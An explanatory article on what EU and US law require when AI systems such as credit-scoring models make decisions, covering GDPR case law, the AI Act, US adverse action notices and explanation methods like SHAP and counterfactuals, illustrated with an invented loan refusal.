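# Explaining AI decisions under the law: what developers, auditors, regulators and affected people each need

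## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and who needs one?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of how or why an AI system produced an output, or of how the system works in general. Banks use AI systems to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and employers use them to sort job candidates. Several bodies of law now require these organisations, or the companies that supply them, to explain the results. AI explanations are older than these laws. MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*.

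There is no agreed definition of explainability, and official definitions differ by audience. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, cites several. US regulators define explainability in terms of how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it by whether the people affected can understand how the system arrived at its result. An engineer's document could meet the US definition but fail the OECD's if those people couldn't understand it.

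### One refusal, five recipients

In an invented case, a woman asks her bank for a loan of €10,000. She earns €30,000 a year, owes €15,000 elsewhere and missed one payment in the past two years. The bank runs her application through a scoring model bought from a software company, which estimates her risk of default at 33%. The bank refuses anyone at 25% or above, so it sends her a letter turning her down.

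A person denied credit will want to know why, and whether she can contest the decision. In legal terms she is the affected person, the individual the decision is about. An explanation might expose a mistake, such as a missed payment that belongs in someone else's file, or tell her what to change before she applies again. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot see why a system decided as it did cannot challenge unfair, discriminatory or erroneous decisions. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied her credit from why she is not creditworthy. An explanation of the model can answer only the first question, because the model picks up statistical patterns, which may be useful proxies without being causes.

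The software company's developers, by contrast, care about her refusal mainly as a possible sign that the model is broken. If the model treats a blank income field as zero, thousands of other applicants have the same problem, and the developers need enough internal detail to find it. The EU's AI Act calls the company the provider, meaning the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Credit scoring is one of the Act's high-risk categories, which carry its strictest duties.

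An auditor asks whether the system behaves as documented, and checks by comparing the documentation with what the model does across many applications. A regulator asks whether the system and its use are lawful, for instance whether the model disadvantages women through an input that stands in for sex, and whether the bank sent the reasons it was required to send. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from insurance supervisors that says auditors and supervisors will need fuller technical information than customers do. That information is of little use to customers. The AI Act lets enforcement authorities obtain a system's source code in some circumstances, but *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), a paper on credit scoring, argues that a consumer with the same code would still have nothing to act on.

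The fifth recipient is the professional user, such as a loan officer who sees the 33% before the letter goes out and can overrule it, or a doctor looking at a model's warning on a scan. These users have to decide whether to rely on the output in a particular case, so they need the explanation before they decide. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers them by requiring that whoever oversees a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. A good explanation will therefore sometimes lead the loan officer to reject the model's output.

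These are roles, and one organisation can hold several of them. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which derives its audiences from legal requirements, groups consumer organisations with affected persons and suggests that the group could also include the company's own complaints staff. That seems right, because a complaints handler at the bank needs to answer the applicant's question, which may differ from what the bank's developers want to know.

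### Faithful and understandable

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the system did to reach its output, and understandable if its intended recipient can follow and use it. It can have either quality without the other. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction, using "explanation accuracy" for faithfulness and "meaningful" for understandability.

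Here is a faithful explanation of the refusal that most applicants could not use. Income and debt are in thousands of euros.

score = −1.0 − 0.05 × income + 0.08 × debt + 0.6 × missed payments

risk of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

With her figures the score is −1.0 − 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.6 = −0.7, and the second line converts that into a risk of 33%. This is everything the model does, and a reader could check it with a calculator. But she cannot learn from the numbers how the result connects to her situation or what she might do about it, which is Górski's objection to giving consumers formulas and weights. A commercial model may also have far more than three inputs.

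Suppose the letter gives "employment stability" as the reason. Martens and colleagues use this example with a model that does not use employment stability as an input, and the formula above does not include it either. She can read the letter easily, but she may then stay two years in a job she dislikes, reapply with the same debts, and be refused again. If she contests the refusal, she will send proof of steady employment, which has no bearing on the decision.

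A bank could produce such a letter by training a text generator on old refusal letters written by its staff, from which it would learn what refusal letters sound like. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes this use of a separate component that learns from human-written explanations, and notes that it does not guarantee faithfulness. It does produce what the paper calls plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since legal consequences can depend on whether the explanation is true. Being plausible is also different from being understandable, as the employment letter convinces her but she cannot use it for anything.

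An explanation can be faithful even when the decision was wrong. Phillips and colleagues separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, a distinction that matters to someone who wants to contest a refusal. If the refusal was based on a missed payment that was really a clerical error, a faithful explanation will name the missed payment, and the applicant can produce the bank statement that proves the error.

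A faithful explanation also does not have to be complete. The explanation "your existing debt, your income and a missed payment" omits every number in the formula but is still true. Phillips and colleagues allow for brief explanations like this, though the more a lender leaves out, the harder it becomes to achieve the two qualities together.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the model as a whole. The formula's weights are global because they are the same for every applicant. The statement that this woman's debt added 1.2 to her score is local. The two kinds of explanation can emphasize different factors, because a model may give income the most weight overall while a poor credit history decides a particular case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators care more about global explanations,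 while individual customers who want a credit decision explained care more about local ones. A regulator cannot tell from this woman's refusal alone whether the bank treats women worse than men, even if the explanation of that refusal is fully faithful.

An interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings can serve as the explanation. Examples are the three-input formula, which statisticians call a logistic regression, and a short decision tree that refuses applicants who owe more than €12,000 and have missed a payment. The explanation is faithful because it is the model itself, but not everyone will understand it. Górski counts such models as readable for people with some expertise, which most borrowers lack. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the view that people can follow about seven rules, so a tree with four hundred branches is too large for most people to follow, even though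 it counts as interpretable. Researchers disagree about whether lenders lose predictive accuracy by choosing simple models. Phillips and colleagues report that some see a trade-off and that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that there has to be one.

If the software company replaces the formula with a large neural network, nobody will be able to read directly how it reaches a decision, and the bank will probably turn to a post-hoc explanation. This is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterward. Many of these methods only need to send the model inputs and collect its outputs. One widely used method, LIME, would make many slightly altered copies of the woman's application, with changes such as a little more income or a little less debt, and record the network's output for each. It would then fit a simple formula to those outputs, giving the most weight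 to the copies closest to her real application, and present that formula as the explanation. Because the formula is separate from the network that made the decision, researchers have to measure how closely the two match.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. It needs a point of comparison, such as the average applicant. If that applicant earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and has 0.5 missed payments on record, their score is −1.9, while hers is −0.7. For a formula this simple, SHAP multiplies each weight by her distance from the average, which splits the gap of 1.2 into 0.5 for income, 0.4 for debt and 0.3 for the missed payment. Income is the main reason, at about 42% of the gap. If she is instead compared with people who only just got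 a loan, and they earn €28,000 on average with the same average debt and missed payments as before, debt becomes the main reason and her income counts slightly in her favour. Both rankings are faithful to the model, but they answer different questions, and she can't tell which one the bank chose if its letter gives the ranking without the comparison.

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the output. The applicant would have got the loan with an income of €38,000, with debts of €10,000, or without the missed payment, since any one of these brings her risk below 25%. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that such statements may suit laypeople better than technical accounts, since she needs no mathematics to understand that paying off €5,000 would have been enough. Some counterfactuals describe changes she cannot make, such as undoing the missed payment.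 Górski therefore treats actionable recourse, which tells people what they can do, as a separate category. Whoever gives the explanation must also choose which true counterfactuals to include. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells an applicant about income, job tenure and loan size but does not mention that a man with the same file would have got the loan.

### Who owes an explanation to whom

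The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679) entitles people who face certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The bank must provide this information because it is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The GDPR also gives people a right to contest such decisions. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), a study of what legal experts expect from explanations, treats an explanation as a precondition for using that right.

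The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*). The deployer must then explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to affected people who request it (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and Górski concludes that for consumer loans the EU's consumer credit rules apply instead.

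If the woman had applied in the United States, the lender would have had to send her an adverse action notice, which follows a refusal of credit or a worsening of its terms. The notice must give her the principal reasons, meaning the main factors behind the decision, or tell her that she can ask for them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It thus explicitly requires faithfulness, whereas "meaningful" in the European texts is closer to understandability.

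Medical devices have softer rules. Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly issued the non-binding good-practice principles in the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles recommend giving the basis for a device's output when that information is available and easy to understand.

| Body of law | Who must explain | To whom | For what purpose |
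|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller | The person who faces an automated decision | To understand the logic of the decision and be able to contest it |
| EU AI Act | The provider, then the deployer of a high-risk system | The provider to the deployer; the deployer to the affected person | To let the deployer interpret and use the output properly; to show the affected person the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
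| US credit-decision notice rules | The lender | The applicant or borrower | To give the principal reasons for a refusal or for worse terms |
| Medical device guidance (not binding) | The device maker | Health professionals, patients, and bodies that make decisions about the device | To support safe use, informed decisions and the detection of errors |

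## What must people be told about automated decisions under the GDPR?

The GDPR, the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Several of its provisions deal with automated decisions, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether together they gave people a right to have a decision explained. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

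### Which decisions the rules cover

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, in the regulation's introduction, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although it is worded as a right, the article works as a ban. People do not have to invoke it to be protected, as Thomas Helbing explains in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. The controller may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

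Article 22 does not apply if a human genuinely makes the decision. According to Helbing, someone with real authority to decide must intervene, and a formal sign-off does not count. An Amsterdam appeal court applied this test to four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that Uber failed to show meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably still apply to a bank whose loan officer could overrule a 33% default risk but approves whatever the screen shows.

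The GDPR's specific rules on automated decisions mainly address fully automated ones. If the loan officer actually makes the decision, the borrower may still have a claim to an explanation under the EU Consumer Credit Directive or Article 86 of the AI Act.

### What the controller must provide

Three articles contain the duty to inform, in almost identical words. They differ mainly in when the duty arises.

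| Provision | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When the controller collects data from the person | Disclosure that automated decisions take place, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences for the person |
| Article 14(2)(g) | When the data comes from somewhere else, such as a credit agency | The same |
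| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks, which may be after the decision | The same |
| Article 12(1) | Whenever the controller provides any of this information | A concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, in clear and plain language |
| Article 22(3) | When the controller relies on the contract or consent exception | At least a chance to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision |

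The bank that refused the woman a €10,000 loan should have told her about the scoring in its privacy notice when she applied. After the refusal, she can ask the bank for the information again under Article 15. The old dispute was about whether the bank's reply had to address her own refusal or could repeat the general description from the notice.

Recital 71 includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" in its list of safeguards, but Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation. A recital is a statement of reasons at the front of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

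Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 article that the GDPR contains no right to explanation of automated decisions. They said legislators had kept that right out of the binding text, and that Articles 13 to 15 require only general information about how a system works. A notice under Article 13 is sent before any decision is made, and they reasoned that Article 15 should require the same information because it uses the same words. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights. A paragraph written for every applicant gives little help to a person who wants to contest a refusal.

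### Credit scores as decisions

In December 2023, the Court of Justice also rejected the argument that credit agencies decide nothing because they only calculate a score and a bank or shop decides what to do with it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret.

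The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score draws heavily on it in choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the agency would not have owed applicants an explanation of how it calculated the score, because only the lender would have counted as making a decision. Lenders usually cannot explain scores they buy, so applicants could have been left without an explanation.

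Whether the ruling applies depends on how an agency's customers use its score. If they treat it as one consideration among many, the agency has a better argument that they make the decision. The reasoning may also reach beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner observed that AI systems often prepare decisions for organisations, much as credit agencies do, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. An employer that automatically rejects every candidate whose bought-in score falls below a threshold would be in a similar position to OQ's lender.

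### A refused phone contract

The SCHUFA judgment established who might owe an explanation, but not what the explanation had to contain. A case from Vienna raised that question. A mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer known as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (then called Bisnode) found that she was not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month.

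CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, finding that CK had not received enough information to understand how it had arrived at her score. The company had told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

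This decision became final, yet CK still got nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to do so on the ground that the company had already complied, although it had sent her no further information since the judgment. She sued again, this time before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

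- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example the boundaries of an age band.

The expert also said the company would have to give CK a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check all this.

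The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account was untrue. The information sent to CK, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the profiling that led to the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. "Equal weighting" is an easy explanation to understand, but it was unfaithful if the company had actually weighed her data differently. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 15 entitled her to check.

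### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU started with the word "meaningful", which varies between the official translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish emphasise importance. In German and English, the word can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both relevant and understandable.

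The CJEU reasoned that, for an automated decision, the main purpose of the information is to let people use their Article 22(3) rights to express a view and contest the outcome, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Based on this purpose and recital 71, the court found that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The sceptics were right that the recital could not create this right alone, but the court rejected their reading of Article 15, which now covers the individual result as well as the general method.

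The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. With the words "actually applied", the judges required the explanation to be faithful to the real calculation, although Article 15 seems on its face to be mostly about making the explanation understandable. A company cannot comply by giving a clear and sensible account of some other calculation.

The CJEU did not, however, adopt the expert's list. Merely sending a complex mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judgment does not stop a controller from sending the formula with an explanation that the recipient can follow. A controller cannot plead that its system is too complicated to explain. However complex the operations, the person must be able to understand which of their personal data were used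 in the decision.

For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that a national court could accept, for example, an explanation of how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, which the CJEU cited, similarly ask controllers to find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, and do not necessarily expect them to disclose the full algorithm.

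In an adequate letter about the €10,000 loan, the bank might tell the applicant that it used her income, existing debts and missed payment, and that it would have approved the loan if she had owed €10,000 or earned €38,000. The formula alone would be inadequate because she would not be able to understand it. The "employment stability" letter would also be inadequate, because it would not accurately describe how the decision was made.

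The judgment requires a lender to disclose which data its model used. If the model in Martens and colleagues' example takes sex as an input, the lender could not leave that out by giving the applicant only a true counterfactual. But if the model discriminates through an innocent-looking proxy, the applicant would see only the proxy and would not learn of the discrimination.

The suggestion about varying the data is also permissive, since the judges wrote only that a national court "could" find it sufficient. They did not specify how many variations to give, or whether the controller must rank the factors. They also did not consider whether an approximation from a post-hoc method such as LIME describes the procedure "actually applied". That question hardly arises for the three-input formula, because the bank can calculate the effect of every change exactly. A lender with a large neural network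 can also test individual changes by running the model again, but any general account of the model's "principles" is much harder to verify.

### Checking the data and checking the explanation

In CK's case, the CJEU put different kinds of checking under different parts of Article 15. People's right to check that their personal data is correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give them access to the data itself. If a loan applicant gets a copy of her file and finds somebody else's missed payment in it, she can demand a correction under Article 16 without knowing how the model works.

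Personal data includes data that the controller generates, so CK was entitled to see the actual credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet had prepared for the phone operator, if the company had withheld it. She could see from the profile that it contradicted the favourable score, but not why. The reason for the difference is part of the "logic involved", so Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain how it had arrived at the profile that was used.

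It would be harder for CK to tell whether this new explanation was true. The expert's list of other people's scores could help. If the company claimed to weigh age and address in a certain way, CK could check whether people with similar values had received the scores this method would produce. The Vienna court thought that without some such check the right to an explanation would be useless, since any controller could provide false information. The CJEU required the company to explain what it actually did, but did not give the person a general right to the material needed to test that explanation.

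The applicant can test a counterfactual explanation. If the bank tells her that debts of €10,000 would have been low enough, she can pay off €5,000 and apply again with the same income. A second refusal would give her grounds to doubt the explanation, unless the bank has changed the model. Because this test is expensive, the practical route for most people is a complaint to the data protection authority, which can demand from the controller all the information the authority needs for its work.

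### When the controller claims a trade secret

Scoring companies have good reason for secrecy, because a person who knows exactly how a score works may be able to manipulate it, and a competitor could copy it. If the formula is as simple as the one in the loan example, applicants could even work it out by combining what each of them is told. That formula has four unknown numbers (a constant and three weights), so four applicants with sufficiently different files could calculate all of them from their own data and exact risk scores. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

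Austria's data protection law normally denied access to personal data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a general rule, because the right of access and the protection of secrets must be weighed against each other case by case, and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the contested material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much of it the affected person may see. The authority or court should prefer a way of informing the person that does not infringe anyone else's rights. The person should not be refused all information.

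This takes the decision away from the company that benefits from secrecy. It also lets the authority check faithfulness without making the model public, by comparing the formula and other people's scores with what the company told the applicant. The Vienna court had proposed this check and asked what rights CK would have if only the judge saw the evidence. The CJEU did not answer that question in detail. CK may have to trust the authority's conclusion about documents she has never read, though that is still better than having to trust the company's.

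The procedure should also be needed less often than the parties in Vienna assumed, because an explanation that names the data and describes how changes to it would affect the result reveals much less than the complete formula. The judgment does not ordinarily require a company to disclose the formula, so a company that invokes trade secrecy to avoid giving even this explanation has a weak case.

### Decisions and fines since the judgment

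Austrian authorities soon applied the two rulings to other credit agencies' practices. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that on 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that a credit agency had given inadequate information about the purposes of its processing and the logic of its automated decisions. The person had complained more than six years earlier, in December 2018. CK had won her first court case over five years before the Luxembourg judgment. Few people will pursue a complaint about a refused contract for that long, however strong their legal right.

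The Austrian data protection authority decided another case faster, in September 2025, thirteen months after the privacy group noyb filed the complaint. The energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft had automatically rejected a customer because of a credit score from the agency KSV1870. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority treated the agency's calculation and transmission of the score as a prohibited automated decision, which applies the SCHUFA reasoning to electricity supply. The authority restricted the processing and ordered both companies to make disclosures.

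In Germany, the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 over refused credit card applications. The company's software had rejected the applicants without human intervention, and the company then answered with boilerplate (datenschutz notizen, *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*). The authority announced the fine in an interim report on 30 September 2025 (Clyde & Co, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine*, 2025). Some of the rejected applicants had good credit scores. The fine ranks 253rd among 3,059 under the GDPR (GDPR Enforcement Tracker, *ETid 2892*).

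There was some precedent for Hamburg's action. In May 2023, before either Court of Justice ruling, the Berlin authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 after an automated system refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit history. The customer had asked for the reasons, and the GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(3) among the provisions involved. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner". The Court of Justice later set a similar standard, requiring explanations to be both faithful and understandable.

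These cases show that a company takes a risk if it sends a standard letter or nothing useful. They give much less guidance to a bank that makes a serious attempt and wants to know whether three factors and two counterfactuals are enough. The suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment remains the most concrete authority on that question. Nearly all the enforcement concerns consumer scoring, but an earlier Dutch case concerned drivers' work. Turki reports that in 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. The Uber drivers had asked how the company's systems for matching, pricing and ratings affected their work.

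### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. One change would affect when an automated decision counts as "necessary" for a contract. At present, it can count against the controller if a human could make the decision equally effectively. Under the proposal, the possibility of a human decision would no longer prevent the controller from automating it.

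Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the change to the case of the deactivated Uber drivers. According to Turki, they concluded that it would strengthen Uber's position, because Uber could argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even though staff could have done the job. The drivers could still argue that Uber had failed to provide the safeguards in Article 22(3), because the right to contest a decision applies even when automation is permitted.

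The Commission also wanted to restructure the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were also cautious. The Council's explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a compromise that preserved the prohibition, as several governments had requested, but kept the looser test of necessity. Its further draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took the same approach.

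Allowing more automation would not by itself reduce what people can ask to have explained. Article 15(1)(h) applies to automated decisions whether or not they fall under an exception, so a bank that automated more refusals would have to give more explanations. The proposed limits on access requests threaten the right to an explanation more directly. The Commission's version would help an employer resist a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute rather than to protect personal data. The Council's June draft focuses on abusive intent, which the controller would have to demonstrate. Its examples include offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit, and using a request to adversely affect court proceedings. A borrower who wants to contest an automated refusal could rebut an accusation of abuse by citing the CJEU, which has held that enabling people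 to contest such decisions is the main purpose of the information. A worker gathering material for a lawsuit over dismissal could find it harder to show that the request was legitimate.

None of this is law yet, and as of December 2026 the existing text of Article 22 still applies. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that.

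## What reasons must a lender give for refusing credit?

Lenders in the United States had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974, at first to stop lenders from discriminating against women, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces two purposes in the law's history. Lenders who have to explain their refusals are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct errors or improve their applications.

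Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the detailed rules. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid giving reasons by having a loan officer make the decision.

### What the notice must contain

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A notice of refusal must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to reply. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally.

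A notice is insufficient if it cites only the lender's "internal standards or policies" or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. If the woman who wanted €10,000 had applied to an American bank, the bank could not have told her only that her 33% risk of default was above its 25% limit. She would not learn from that which parts of her file produced the 33%. The CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) for scored applications states that the applicant did not score enough points, but it also has a space for the reasons.

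If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. For example, under the CFPB commentary, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lender therefore cannot replace a strange reason with a more sensible one, and the "employment stability" letter would be unlawful because the model never used employment stability.

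The regulation sets no maximum number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) observe in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that lenders treat four as the limit in practice. The lender also does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

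American law thus requires a faithful explanation but allows it to contain very little detail. A letter listing "income, existing debt, missed payment" would comply, although the applicant would not learn that debts of €10,000 would have been low enough. She could guess that less debt is better, but with some factors she could not guess which direction would help. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over people who have stayed five or more. Someone whose letter gives "length of employment" as the reason would not know whether their time in the job was too short or too long.

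The commentary also covers decisions that involve both a model and a person. If the model alone refuses the application, the reasons must come from the model. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If a borderline score sends the application to an officer who then refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages, and the advice about four reasons applies to the combined total. Lenders that refuse anyone with a particular mark against them, such as a bankruptcy, must name that mark.

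### The factors behind a credit score

A second American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires another list in many of these letters. A lender that used a credit score in refusing an application must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. The list can include a fifth factor if one of the factors is the number of inquiries, or times companies checked the person's credit file.

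Those key factors explain the credit score, which may be only one part of the lender's decision. Suppose high card balances lower an applicant's score, but the lender refuses her because her income is too small for the loan. Her letter should give income as the principal reason and card balances as a key factor behind the score. The CFPB commentary states that a lender does not satisfy the ECOA duty to give reasons by disclosing the key factors, or by telling the applicant that it consulted her credit report. If the lender refused her because the report showed unpaid debts, the letter must name the unpaid debts.

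Both lists can be accurate, but an applicant who doesn't know that the lists answer different questions may well act on the wrong one. In this example, she could spend a year paying off her credit cards and still not earn enough for the loan.

### Two lawful ways to choose the reasons

If an applicant falls short on ten factors and the lender gives four reasons, the lender needs a way to rank the factors. The commentary describes two methods, which compare the applicant's points on each factor either with the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. With either method, the lender names the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

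In an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 100, an applicant gets 20 points for her credit history, 35 for how she uses her credit cards and 15 for recent inquiries. Her total is 70, so the lender refuses her and gives two reasons.

| | Credit history | Card use | Recent inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 35 | 15 | 70 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 30 | 50 | 23 | 103 |
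| Her gap to those who just passed | **10** | **15** | 8 | 33 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 46 | 35 | 126 |
| Her gap to all applicants | **25** | 11 | **20** | 56 |

Her largest gaps are in card use and credit history when she is compared with people who barely passed, but in credit history and inquiries when she is compared with all applicants. Her file and score are the same in both cases, and both letters would be lawful and faithful, but she would probably react to them differently. She might pay down her balances after the letter about card use, or stop applying for credit and wait after the one about inquiries. The letter about inquiries would not mention card use, although that is where she is furthest behind the people who barely passed.

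She cannot tell from either letter how much improvement would be enough. If her card use and credit history matched those of applicants who narrowly passed, she would gain 25 points and reach 95, which is still a refusal. If her credit history and inquiries matched the average for all applicants, she would gain 45 points and reach 115.

The commentary also allows any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of either method. Because the two methods' results can differ widely, this leaves lenders a lot of room. Barocas and colleagues note that it is unclear whether lenders actually use these methods. They also point out that both methods compare the applicant with an average, whereas a counterfactual explanation compares her with the line between approval and refusal. Comparing her with an average tends to highlight her most extreme weaknesses, which may not be the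 ones she could most easily fix.

Shanklin and colleagues prefer to compare a refused applicant with people who only just qualified. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused rather than approved her, and to teach her where she fell short. People who just qualified are a better guide to both than people who qualified easily. That seems right for an applicant who plans to try again, but it is an argument about what lenders should do, and the commentary still allows them to compare her with all applicants.

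### When the model has no points to compare

On a scorecard, each factor has its own points. Many newer credit models instead combine hundreds of small decision trees, and the effect of one factor depends on the others. A lender using such a model has to calculate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP, which requires further choices.

A lender that explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with people who passed must choose which of them to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of her available card credit. When she was compared with a broad group of people who had narrowly passed, her late payments were the main reason for her lower score. When she was compared only with narrow passers whose payment histories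 were more like hers, who used just 27% of their card credit on average, her card use became the main reason. Even if the commentary preferred comparisons with near-passing applicants, a lender could follow it and still produce two letters with different main reasons from the same model.

A lender also has to choose how to treat factors that raise an applicant's risk score only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method for writing these notices that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed, and that the bank later sought to patent. The method, a version of SHAP, compares the applicant with a single approved profile and divides the difference in risk score among groups of related inputs. In their example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5.

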